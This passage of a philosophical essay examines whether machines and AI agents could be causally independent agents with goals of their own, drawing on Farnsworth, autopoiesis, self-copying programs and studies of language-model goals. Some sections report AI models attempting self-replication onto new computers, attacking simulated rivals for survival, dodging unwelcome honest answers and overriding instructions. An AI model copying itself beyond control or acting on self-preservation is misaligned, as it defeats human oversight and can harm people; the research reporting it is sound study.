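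The defenders have not yet fully answered the complaint about research. Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin who believes that all organisms can act for reasons, told Quanta Magazine that a key question is what the concept of agency adds. His colleague Henry Potter wants researchers to develop ways to measure its different dimensions. According to the essay, no proper theory of this kind exists. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) try to supply one. They require an agent to change how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what might happen, and to do so through an organisation that regenerates itself. Their provisional list of measurable signs would let researchers test whether a particular system qualifies. They also apply the framework to artificial systems, so its usefulness doesn't depend on assuming that only organisms can qualify.

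If DiFrisco and Gawne are right, Soto and Sonnenschein can't say that bacteria are real agents and machines are only imitations. Both would be as-if agents, with apparent goals that came from natural selection in bacteria and from design and training in machines. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that one can test claims about an organism's own goals only when it can report its mental states. Unlike a bacterium, a language model can produce sentences that read like such reports, but researchers would still have to find out whether they describe anything inside the model.

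## Whether a machine could become causally independent

The Nobles take causal independence, their first condition for agency, from the biologist Farnsworth. In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017), Farnsworth concluded that no existing robot was independent in the required sense, but left open the possibility that one could be.

### Five conditions

Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, means by causal independence that nobody could predict what an organism will do next from its surroundings alone, because that also depends on information built into the organism. He doesn't claim that organisms escape the laws of physics, and everything an organism does still has causes that go back to before it existed.

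For example, when a sugar molecule sticks to a receptor in a bacterium's membrane, the receptor changes the chemistry inside, and that chemistry determines whether the bacterium swims on or turns. The sugar doesn't push the bacterium towards food, because the receptor is a transducer, which lets a signal through without the force that carried it. Cameras and thermometers do the same for a robot.

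Farnsworth counts something as an agent only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- **D1:** There is a definite entity that could have agency.
- **D2:** The entity has viable alternative actions to select from.
- **D3:** Nothing prevents it from taking at least two of them.
- **D4:** Its "will" comes from a non-random process inside it.
- **D5:** In similar circumstances, it might act differently because of a different will that it also generated internally.

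An agent's will, in this sense, is the immediate cause of its action and depends on a goal and the agent's own state. The 2017 paper used the same list to define free will.

Most of the argument depends on D1, though it looks trivial, because we can't say that a system controls itself without saying where the system ends. Farnsworth finds that boundary by tracing causes. If A affects B, B affects C, and C affects A, then the state of each part depends partly on the others, and the loop separates the three from anything that merely acts on them from outside. He then adds a stronger requirement, that the system must also construct itself, as a cell does.

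He isn't fully committed to the stronger requirement. In 2017 he conceded that a system might not need to build itself materially to determine its own behaviour, and in 2018 he wrote that requiring autopoiesis may be too strict. Whether the requirement holds matters for machines, because many contain loops of causes but none builds itself.

Farnsworth's main reason for requiring self-construction is the philosopher Galen Strawson's argument that nothing is ultimately responsible for its actions unless it caused itself. But Farnsworth concludes that no agent passes this test completely. Even in humans, the highest goal comes from natural selection, not from their own choice. If humans can be agents anyway, Strawson's argument is a poor reason to exclude a machine just because somebody built it.

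Farnsworth thinks an agent needs both organisational closure and an internal goal, and that so far only organisms have had both. A whirlpool has closure in his sense, since its own motion maintains its shape, but it has no goal. A thermostat has a goal, the temperature on its dial, but does nothing to maintain itself.

### Counting levels of will

Independence can also come in degrees. Farnsworth measures it by *will-nestedness*, or N, which is the number of levels of goal-setting inside a system.

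If outside causes entirely determine what a system does, N is 0. A star also scores 0, although it stays much the same size for billions of years. Its gravity and pressure happen to balance, but it contains no target value and nothing that acts to return it to one.

*E. coli* scores N = 1. In the simplified model Farnsworth uses, the bacterium swims ahead until the sugar concentration reaches a threshold, then tumbles randomly for a set time. Both the threshold and the tumbling time are inside the bacterium, so its behaviour depends partly on its own organisation. But natural selection set both values, and the bacterium can't choose others. If it could adjust them to suit a plan of its own, N would be 2.

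Animals that learn score 2 or more. The sea slug *Aplysia* repeats feeding movements that have brought it a reward, so its own experience changes the rules for its later behaviour. Farnsworth also gives a 2 to organisms that select between competing kinds of action, and these may include some single-celled organisms. *Stentor*, a single cell that lives attached to a surface, lets go if something irritates it often enough, then searches for a new site and ignores things it would normally react to. He expects most or all vertebrates to reach 2 and presumes that humans score highest.

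The number of levels in a system can depend on how one describes it. Suppose a thermostat lowers its target temperature at night. One could describe it as following a single rule that includes the time of day, or as having one rule that adjusts another. The heating behaves the same either way, but only the second description seems to contain two levels.

Farnsworth sketches a "free-will machine" with three parts. The first models the agent and its surroundings and lists the available actions, the second predicts where each action would lead, and the third picks the action that best serves the agent's goal. He thinks artificial computers could do this fairly easily, and that robots lack free will because they lack closure.

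He also counts levels only within a closed system. The sub-goals an AI agent sets itself therefore don't count, and AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, ranks below a bacterium that can't learn.

### Measuring independence

Farnsworth suggests that researchers might measure causal independence using *integrated information*, which is roughly the information in a whole system beyond what its parts contain separately. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed this measure for a theory of consciousness, but researchers can use it without accepting the theory.

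Two switches can illustrate the idea. Suppose each switch moves to whatever position the other was in a moment ago. You can predict both next positions if you know both current ones, but you can't predict a switch's next position from its own current position alone. On a simple version of the measure, the pair has two bits of integrated information, all of it due to the connection. If each switch stayed where it was, the connection would add nothing and the measure would be zero.

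The calculation becomes impractical as the number of parts grows, because it requires finding the division of the system that loses the least information. There are 511 ways to divide ten parts into two groups, and about 10⁸³ ways to divide the 277 neurons in one network of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers therefore estimate the quantity from records of a system's activity. Farnsworth cites a group that did this with activity from a computer model of the worm's neurons and got positive values under a wide range of conditions.

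Integrated information measures how tightly a machine's parts are connected. Even a perfect calculation of it would not answer the main question about machines, which is whether the machine produced those parts. The two switches score above zero, although somebody else made them and wired them together.

### A Mars rover and an AI agent

A Mars rover has its own power supply and can operate millions of kilometres from the nearest person. Farnsworth still considers it a tool, like a very sophisticated hammer, because people gathered its materials, assembled it and programmed its goals. But he thinks the rover and its human design team together seem to meet the closure condition.

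The discussion of Hossaini's energy rules described a software agent that earns money online and spends it on rented servers. The table gives a plausible reading of how the same conditions apply to that agent, though Farnsworth discusses only the rover's closure.

| Condition | Mars rover alone | AI agent on rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| D1: a definite entity | Fails, because people built and programmed it | Fails, because other people make and repair its hardware |
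| D2: alternative actions | Can take different routes | Can take different jobs and use different tools |
| D3: free to take them | Yes, within the mission's limits | Yes, unless the server company cuts it off |
| D4: internal, non-random will | Works out plans, but for goals that engineers gave it | Works out plans, but its aims came from training and instructions |
| D5: could will otherwise | Only as far as its program lets it revise a plan | Often changes its plan when something goes wrong |

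It isn't clear whether the AI agent is the file that stores the trained model, one running copy of the model, or all the copies together. The file does nothing until a computer runs it, and a running copy can't replace a faulty memory chip. The AI system does well on D2 and D5, but on Farnsworth's account this doesn't make it an agent, because its choices don't belong to a closed entity.

Farnsworth's verdict on the rover and its team is harder to accept. The designers don't grow their own food, and they probably buy the rover's chips from someone else. If we include everything they depend on, the closed system expands to farms, mines and chip factories, and eventually to most of the world economy. Farnsworth could draw the boundary more narrowly, since he allows a closed system to take in energy and materials. But then he needs a way to tell whether something from outside is just material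 or part of the organisation.

### Where Farnsworth differs from the other biologists

Farnsworth treats biological organisation as *multiply realisable*, which means that the same organisation could be built from different materials. A computer, for example, can run on transistors or on water pipes and valves. He thinks that electronic circuits could in principle embody the whole system that controls *Stentor's* behaviour, and he considers autopoiesis possible in potentially any medium. Soto and Sonnenschein therefore can't rely on his account to support their claim that agency can't be separated from the materials of living things.

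Farnsworth also has a much lower opinion of chance than the Nobles do. D4 requires an agent's will to come from a non-random process, and he writes that "randomness is not a choice". If random noise in a nerve makes a woman's arm jerk and knock over a glass, the movement comes from inside her body, but she doesn't choose it.

The two views are compatible if chance only supplies the options. *E. coli* tumbles in a random direction, but its internal chemistry determines when it tumbles. The Nobles likewise say that a comparator picks an option because it fits the problem. On this reading, though, the agent's independence comes from how it selects an option, and it wouldn't matter whether the options came from chance or a fixed list.

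D5 requires that the agent could have acted otherwise. Farnsworth follows List in arguing that this does not require chance, because a system can have deterministic components and still have alternatives as an agent. A fully deterministic machine could therefore meet all five conditions if it had closure.

### A robot that orders its own parts

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, describes a self-maintaining robot that he thinks ordinary engineering could produce. (He is answering people who say that AI can't be conscious because it isn't autopoietic.) The robot runs on sunlight and walks towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if it runs out of power.

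When part of its left leg breaks, the robot orders a replacement. It scans the new part, rejects it if it's incompatible, and otherwise releases the damaged part and installs the new one. It has three processors, so if one fails, the other two can keep it running until a replacement arrives. It also monitors its plastic shell for cracks and replaces damaged pieces.

The obvious objection is that a machine that orders a leg hasn't made the leg itself. *Self-Concern Across Scales* similarly distinguishes between machines that build copies of themselves from supplied materials and systems that continually synthesise their own parts. It notes that self-replicating robots had so far only built copies from supplied materials.

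Schwitzgebel answers that humans also depend on things they can't make, such as vitamins and some amino acids, and sometimes order them online. He adds that the robot could do a little manufacturing, such as joining three pieces into a leg.

The robot's need for a processor is only partly like a human's need for vitamins. Humans have to get nine of the 20 standard amino acids from food, but the body builds many thousands of different proteins from those 20. The robot receives its processor, probably its most complicated part, already finished. In this respect the robot resembles a virus, which the biologists don't count as an agent.

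Still, this is a difference of degree. Engineers could design a robot that moulded its own shell, then one that also wound its own motors, and so on. Some parasitic bacteria have lost the ability to make most of their amino acids and take them from their hosts, yet they are cells and so count as agents on Soto and Sonnenschein's view. It would be hard to deny agency to a robot that made as large a share of itself as those bacteria do. So the objection works against the robot that Schwitzgebel describes, but not against his broader claim that a machine could be autopoietic.

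His boldest suggestion is that a desktop computer is arguably already minimally autopoietic, because it fends off viruses, updates its software and sometimes prompts its owner to install new parts. This sets the standard for self-maintenance far too low, since prompting an owner to do maintenance would also count in favor of a hinge that squeaks until it is oiled.

### Can a computer have closure?

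*Enactive autonomy in computational systems* (Villalobos and Dewhurst, 2017) argues that some computers already meet two standard criteria for autonomy. One is operational closure, meaning that a system's activity feeds back into itself. The other is that the system's own structure determines how it responds. Both criteria come from enactivism, a school of thought that rejects the idea that minds are computers, partly because it regards organisms as autonomous and computers as controlled from outside.

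They explain closure with a thermostat. If its sensor is in one house and its radiator is in another, the sensor affects the radiator but the radiator never affects the sensor. If both are in the same house, the radiator warms the air, the air warms the sensor, and the sensor turns off the radiator. The parts are the same in both cases, but only the second arrangement is a closed loop.

A physical Turing machine has a similar loop, because its head writes symbols on the tape and later reads them back. It also arguably meets the second criterion. iCog's *enactivism computation and autonomy* points out that although people can program many computers, a computer's physical structure still determines its basic operations.

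This shows that computation is compatible with one kind of closure, in which the parts of a loop influence one another. But the parts don't produce one another. The radiator doesn't make the sensor, and the head doesn't make the tape. Enactivists also require precariousness, meaning that an autonomous system must keep acting or cease to exist. Villalobos and Dewhurst briefly suggest that someone could design a precarious Turing machine, but precariousness alone wouldn't make it produce its own parts.

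*Conscious enactive computation* (2018) tries to improve their argument by considering machines that return to an earlier state after a series of steps. But any deterministic machine with a finite number of states will eventually repeat itself if it receives no new input. A traffic light, for example, does so every couple of minutes. This kind of closure is therefore too common to be a good test of agency.

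If Farnsworth's weaker requirement, a loop of causes, is enough for D1, then a thermostat in a house meets D1, and machines have met it for a long time. The claim that no machine is causally independent therefore depends on the stronger requirement that a system must build itself.

### Robots that grow

The robots in *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) are probably the closest that conventional robots have come to causal independence. Under the paper's two rules for "robot metabolism", a robot must grow using only its own abilities or with help from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robot parts.

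The robots are built from Truss Links, motorised bars with a magnetic connector at each end. Each link weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main demonstration, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a larger flat shape. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which increased its speed down a slope by over 66.5%.

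This kind of robot could also replace a part. A link detaches from its neighbours when its battery runs low. The seven-link robot attached itself to a fresh link, shed the dead one, toppled over twice to get into position and picked up the replacement. It was walking again after about six minutes.

However, a person with a keyboard controlled the links in all the physical experiments. The first tetrahedron came after 37 attempts, during which the researchers kept adjusting the course and the operator learned to steer. The researchers also ran 2,000 simulations in which the links moved at random for 20 simulated minutes. The flat shape formed in 44.3% of them, but the tetrahedron never did.

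These robots can reorganise and replace their parts, but they can't make new parts. People built each link from over $200 worth of materials, including motors and batteries that no arrangement of links could produce. Wyder and colleagues accept that even a self-sustaining population of such robots would still need a supply of robot material. The robots also didn't control their own behaviour, although better software might make that possible long before anyone builds a robot that can make a motor.

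### Xenobots

Living cells can already make their own parts, so some researchers start with them. *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes xenobots, small clusters of frog cells. The clusters moved around a dish and gathered loose cells into new clusters that looked and moved like the old ones, a way of reproducing not known in any animal or plant.

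Kriegman and colleagues had not altered the cells' genes, and the ability to replicate had not specifically evolved. They also used AI to search for body shapes that would improve replication, and the search produced a C-shape like Pac-Man. According to the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*, parents of this shape produced four generations of descendants.

Xenobots come much closer to closure than the Truss Links, but their closure comes from the frog cells they are made of. Each cell maintains its own membrane and makes its own proteins, as it would have done in an embryo. In *Biological Robots*, Kriegman explains that bringing inanimate objects to life is very hard and asks why one shouldn't start with living materials instead. Closure is incomplete at the level of the cluster, because xenobots gather the cells for their offspring but researchers have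 to supply those cells.

Xenobots therefore show that people can design new living things, but not that a machine can become one. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, writes that there were still no credible examples of people producing life from non-living starting points.

### Programs that copy themselves

Self-copying is much easier in software, and it can even begin by accident. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each string as a program. Their programming language has only ten instructions, such as moving along the string, adding one to a byte, or copying a byte from one place to another, so most random bytes do nothing.

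In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program and split it again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner, and nothing rewarded copying. Even so, self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. When a self-copier S meets another program F, the result is

S + F → 2S

The copier uses F as "food", but gets only 64 bytes of space from it. One copier copied itself backwards, but the copy was identical because the copier was a palindrome.

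*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, July 2026) found that copiers could arise without interactions between programs, although they needed those interactions to spread. The team built a detector that tests whether an individual program copies itself, so they no longer had to wait for copiers to take over. They tested about 5 million interacting programs on average before finding the first copier, but only about 94,000 when they generated programs at random from a well-chosen mix of bytes.

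So self-copiers are fairly easy to find in this language, but they may be much harder to find in others. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw one arise in a language called SUBLEQ, where the shortest handwritten copier is much longer.

The programs copy their own code, but they don't make the interpreter, the software that carries out their instructions. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the interpreter is fixed. The researchers also decided where each program begins and ends, whereas a cell makes its own membrane.

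Rosen, whose mathematical arguments Jaeger cites, thought that this kind of dependence rules out living software. He argued that something else in an organism always produces each of its parts, whereas tracing what produces a machine's parts eventually leads outside the machine. Stepney describes a reply that life depends on relationships between symbols, such as those in the genetic code, and that these relationships could also exist in software. She reports that one experiment has demonstrated a form of this "semantic closure", but says the debate continues.

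Both sides may be right about different boundaries. If programs in a simulated world built their own interpreter out of other programs, they would be independent of everything else in that world, but they would still depend on the people who kept the server running.

### AI agents that copy themselves

An AI agent would have the same problem if it escaped its owner's control. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could carry out the separate steps of copying themselves to new computers and staying there. The best models managed many of the steps but not the whole process. Models have become much more capable since then, so these results are a poor guide to what they could do in late 2026.

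An AI agent that succeeded would still lack closure, because people would make and repair its hardware. It would depend on the human economy much as a virus depends on a cell. Even so, it might be very difficult to remove, since a virus can spread widely without making its own machinery.

To achieve closure, machines would have to take over that work as well. Farnsworth's remark about the rover suggests how this could happen gradually. Suppose we start with the rover, its designers and everyone who supplies them, and machines replace the people one job at a time, including mining metals, making chips and repairing the mining and chipmaking machines. If the last person left and everything kept running, the remaining system would produce and maintain all its own parts. No single robot would be causally independent, but on Farnsworth's account the system as a whole could be, even if it contained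 no living cells.

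## Whether a machine's goals could be its own

Machines that mined, built and repaired everything they needed might still do so only because engineers had told them to. The Nobles' second condition for agency is intentionality, which here means acting with a purpose. Critics of machine agency usually add that the purpose must be the agent's own.

People can mean at least three things when they call a goal a system's own: that the system came up with it, that the system maintains it and can revise it, or that the system has something at stake in it. If a girl's parents make her learn the violin and she still practises every evening at thirty, when she could stop whenever she liked, the goal of playing well is surely hers by then, even though she didn't come up with it. A bacterium didn't come up with the goal of finding sugar and can't revise it, but it starves if it fails. An AI agent that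 spends six hours repairing a company's website got the goal from a user. It works out sub-goals and changes them when something breaks, but it loses nothing if the website stays down.

### Assigned goals and inherited goals

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of the objection that machines have only the purposes people give them. In 1980 he argued that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of human purposes. He later called such intentionality derived, in contrast to the intrinsic intentionality of minds. Searle was mainly writing about how words and thoughts can be about things. The word "Paris" on a road sign refers to a city only because people use it that way, whereas a thought about Paris doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it. But the distinction extends easily to goals, since a thermostat has the goal of 20 degrees only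 because someone set the dial.

Searle accepted that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that running a program could be enough.

The Nobles took the idea of intention as a driving force from Liljenström's 2018 work. It sets a different test from Searle's, because a goal that somebody else supplied can still drive what a system does. If a user tells an AI agent to cut a fund's carbon emissions instead of raising its profits, the agent buys different shares. On this reading, AI agents already have intentions, unless the agent has to feel the sense of purpose.

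The usual reply to Searle is that organisms didn't choose their basic goals either. Mitchell, in *Life, agency, and the evolution of free will*, calls staying alive the "prime directive" of living things, and goals such as finding food follow from it. No organism chose that directive, and Farnsworth concedes that this is true even of humans.

Daniel Dennett imagined a person who wants to be frozen and wake up in the twenty-fifth century. She builds a robot to carry her capsule around, find energy and avoid danger for 400 years. The robot will have to make many plans that she can't foresee, but on Searle's view all its goals derive from hers. Dennett argued that by the same reasoning, human goals would derive from our genes, because bodies evolved as vehicles for carrying genes into the next generation. Anyone who thinks human goals are still our own can't deny that the robot's goals are its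 own just because they derive from its builder's.

A thermostat serves the purpose of an owner who wants a warm room, but a bacterium swimming towards sugar isn't serving anyone else's purpose, because natural selection has no intentions. One could therefore say that an organism's goals are its own by default, because nobody else has a claim to them.

But then a machine would also own any goal that nobody meant it to have, and language models seem to have some. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks to choose between and made each model start on the one it picked. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Nearly all preferred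 questions that called for the kind of thing they write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues argue that the training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since training often rewards models for tedious work.

Even if a machine's goal belongs to nobody else, that is only weak evidence that the goal is the machine's own. A car that pulls to the left does something nobody intended, but turning left isn't the car's goal.

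### Whether having something to lose makes a goal one's own

The biologists answer this reply by appealing to precariousness. A bacterium is precarious because it dies if it stops finding food. An AI agent isn't, because anyone with a copy of the model's file can restart it after a failure.

Precariousness, the risk of ceasing to exist, can't by itself make a machine's goals its own. Suppose someone wires a thermostat to a small explosive that goes off if the room gets colder than 18 degrees. The thermostat will now be destroyed if it fails to keep the room warm, but the target temperature is still the householder's goal. A candle flame also goes out without wax, but nobody thinks it has the goal of getting more.

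The biologists could reply that the explosive has nothing to do with how the thermostat works, whereas the bacterium builds itself from the sugar it finds. This is a good reply, but it relies on self-production rather than the danger of failure. If a machine rebuilt itself from what it gathered, its goal of gathering would be its own for the same reason.

Precariousness doesn't seem necessary either, at least for human goals. If a mother learned that she could never die, she would still want her daughter to be happy. People also hold on to goals that endanger them. Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, give the example of a person who goes hungry to keep a promise, and they accept that social and symbolic standards can conflict with biological advantage. Perhaps, among the creatures we know, only those that began with bodily needs could come to care about promises.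 Precariousness would then be part of the explanation of how goals first arose, but it wouldn't follow that a goal becomes one's own only if failure harms whoever holds it.

### Whether training could give a machine's states meaning

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, put more weight on a system's past. They want to show that a whole organism can cause things, and that its surroundings, its parts and the laws of particle physics don't do all the work. They set eight criteria, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

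1. Thermodynamic autonomy: a physical boundary separates the system from its surroundings and helps it stay out of equilibrium with them.
2. Persistence: the system lasts through time, as organisms do by constantly rebuilding themselves.
3. Endogenous activity: the system starts some of its activity itself and doesn't only respond to stimuli.
4. Holistic integration: the parts influence one another so much that no single part determines what the system does.
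5. Low-level indeterminacy: the exact physical state of the system doesn't fully determine its next state.
6. Multiple realisability: many different physical states amount to the same signal and have the same effect. A neuron, for example, often fires when enough input arrives, whatever the exact timing.
7. Historicity: the system's past explains why it responds to signals as it does.
8. Agent-level normativity: things can be good or bad for the system as a whole.

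An AI agent does badly on the criteria about boundaries and activity. It has no boundary of its own to maintain, and its model does nothing between requests. The human brain is active even between tasks, and a task typically adds only 1–2% to the background activity of the relevant areas. The agent does better on multiple realisability, since a neural network can usually produce the same answer from slightly different internal states.

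Historicity matters most for the question of ownership, because Potter and Mitchell use it to explain how a physical state can mean something to a system. The chemistry of a bacterium's receptors explains how it responds to food, but not why it has receptors that work this way. It has them because its ancestors did better when they swam towards food. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the food means something good to the bacterium. They hold that learning can also supply meaning, by strengthening responses that turned out well.

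Training seems to give a machine a history of this kind. Suppose a coding agent rereads its code whenever a test fails. The error message triggers the rereading, but the agent responds this way because rereading tended to earn a reward during training. By Potter and Mitchell's reasoning, the error message could mean to the agent that something has gone wrong. They offer their criteria for any system and don't claim that only living things could meet them. Their version of historicity is more plausible than Soto and Sonnenschein's because it specifies what the history contributes.

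Training selects for whatever the trainers reward, whereas Potter and Mitchell tie meaning to persistence. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it helped earlier bacteria survive. A failed test is bad by the trainers' standard, but it isn't obviously bad for the agent. Companies keep the models that perform well and retire the others, so good performance arguably does help a model persist. Farmers select sheepdogs in the same way, but a hungry sheepdog is badly off however well it herds, and it is hard to name anything similar for a language model. Training can therefore plausibly meet the criterion of historicity but not that of agent-level normativity.

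### Building machines with something at stake

Some researchers have tried to supply what is missing by giving machines needs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a programmer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the state of a body instead. They define an animal's drive as its distance from an ideal internal state:

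D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here each hᵢ is a bodily quantity such as temperature or glucose, hᵢ* is its ideal value, and n and m determine how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. If n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is two degrees too cold and has no other needs has a drive of 4. The drive falls to 1 when the animal warms up by one degree and to 0 when it warms up by another. The first degree earns a reward of 3 and the second a reward of 1, so the same amount of warming earns more reward when the animal is colder.

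Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises these rewards also minimises its total deviation from the ideal state, provided it gives earlier rewards and deviations more weight than later ones. Without this discounting, the total reward is just the initial drive minus the final drive, so an animal that nearly froze and then recovered would receive as much reward as one that stayed warm throughout.

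The theory also accounts for how animals prepare for disturbances to their bodies. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave animals a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days, and when the signal came without the alcohol, the animals became warmer than normal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could either start warming up at the signal or do nothing. The agents learned to warm up, and they also became warmer than normal when no alcohol followed.

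However, these agents had nothing at stake. Their temperature was a number, and the program would have run equally well at any value. Yin and Wu warn that it isn't enough to label a variable "energy" or "pain". They set four tests for what they call functional concern: the variable must help keep the system working, constrain the system's actions in several areas, make the system vulnerable when the variable is disturbed, and be open to change through the system's own history. A robot's battery charge passes the first test, because the robot stops when the battery is empty. It might pass the others if a low charge also affected how the robot explored and which jobs it took on, and if the robot learned from running low. Yin and Wu add that passing all four wouldn't show that a machine experiences anything.

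In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed robots that would come closer to having goals of their own. They observed that people often define machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but don't ask whose goals they are. Their robots would have soft, vulnerable bodies with sensors throughout, and would have to keep those bodies in working order much as organisms regulate their temperature. Man and Damasio suggested that such machines might have an equivalent of feelings, but this was part of a proposed design, not a result from a working robot. Engineers would still choose which states counted as healthy for the robot, but humans didn't choose their own healthy states either, which result from natural selection. The robot's mistakes could damage it regardless of who chose its healthy states.

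Language models have no such bodies, but they sometimes act as if they did. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let eight models control characters in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of creatures that compete for food. Moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and finding food gave 50. The researchers never told the characters to survive, but did tell them that they would die if they ran out of energy and that they could kill others and take their energy.

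In the harshest test, two characters stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. In another test, the characters were told to cross a strip of lethal poison to collect treasure. Three models that always obeyed when the path was safe obeyed only a third of the time, while three others always obeyed.

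Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks evidence of "genuine survival instincts", which they think models absorb from human writing. That claim is too strong. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably only about six trials of each kind, and GPT-4o's 83.3% may mean five attacks in six trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the characters that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7%. It would be harder to persuade a starving animal not to eat. Avoiding the poison may also have helped with the task, since a dead character can't collect treasure, and a character's death didn't change the model itself. Human writing is a plausible source of the behaviour, but it could have taught the models how starving characters act without giving them any wish to survive.

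### How steadily language models pursue goals

A system can maintain a goal without having a stake in it, and researchers have begun to measure how well language models do this. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a model's commitment to a task from its ability. They first tested each model's skills on small tasks, then calculated how well it would do on a larger task if it used those skills fully. Its score is

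(actual result − random result) / (full-use result − random result)

For example, if random choices would produce a 14-centimetre tower of blocks and full use of the model's skills would produce an 18-centimetre one, a model that builds a 17-centimetre tower scores 0.75. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. The models had to measure the blocks with an unreliable instrument, and all of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step towards building something. Encouraging one model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

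AI agents can also lose track of a goal on longer tasks. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to find a set number of items in software repositories. The agents often succeeded when the target was 50, but at 100 they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each test condition. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency. Their failures on long tasks therefore looked more like a loss of direction than the pursuit of a rival goal. The models in both experiments are now old, and the latest AI agents can complete much longer tasks.

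AI models have already become better at resisting outside pressure on their goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising emissions, then sent them news and emails that favoured profit. All four models drifted from their goal to some degree. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which hardly drifted over 30 rounds. But when some of these models took over from an older one that had already drifted, they continued in the wrong direction. They seem to have taken their goal partly from the record of the older model's actions, as if those actions had been their own.

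However, persisting in a goal doesn't make it one's own. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a test that rates AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system gets a low mark for purpose if people can easily redirect it and a higher one if it keeps its goal despite distractions. This is a reasonable way to measure persistence, but the violinist's goal is her own partly because she could give it up for a good reason. When Menon and colleagues changed models' instructions halfway through from maximising profit to minimising emissions, two models consistently kept pursuing profit. This may have been mere inertia, since the models may not have detected the change.

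Researchers can also look for the goal inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model move through a grid to a target square. They could decode a rough map of its position and the target's from its internal activity, and its moves broadly fitted that map. This is some evidence that the model represented the goal and didn't just behave as if it had one. However, in runs with no door to unlock, it still picked up a key 17% of the time.

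These experiments mostly concern goals that people had just assigned. A better sign of ownership would be a value that a model brings to a task and keeps when its instructions oppose it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports something like this in coding agents, which were much more likely to break an instruction that went against values such as security and privacy than one that supported them. The values presumably came from training, but they could still be the agents' own, just as the violinist's love of music is her own even though it came from her upbringing.

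It is less clear how stable such values are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' economic choices broadly satisfy standard tests of consistency, and that every model tested is risk-averse. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models have more coherent preferences. But in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues collected over 1.2 million choices from five models and found that many preferences depended on whether the model was writing, say, a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

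If a model's preferences change with the character it plays, they might belong to the character rather than the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tests this by training a simple detector to predict a model's choices from its internal activity while the model acts as an ordinary assistant. The same detector partly predicts the model's choices when it plays other characters. Some of the model's preferences therefore seem to carry over between characters.

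## Whether creativity needs the living use of chance

Noble and Noble's third condition for agency is creativity. They hold that organisms are creative because they harness chance, and that a program with a random number generator isn't, because people put the randomness there. This could be a claim about what machines can come up with, or about who deserves the credit for it. Experiments can test only the first claim, and there is now plenty of evidence about it.

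### Flies with nothing to look at

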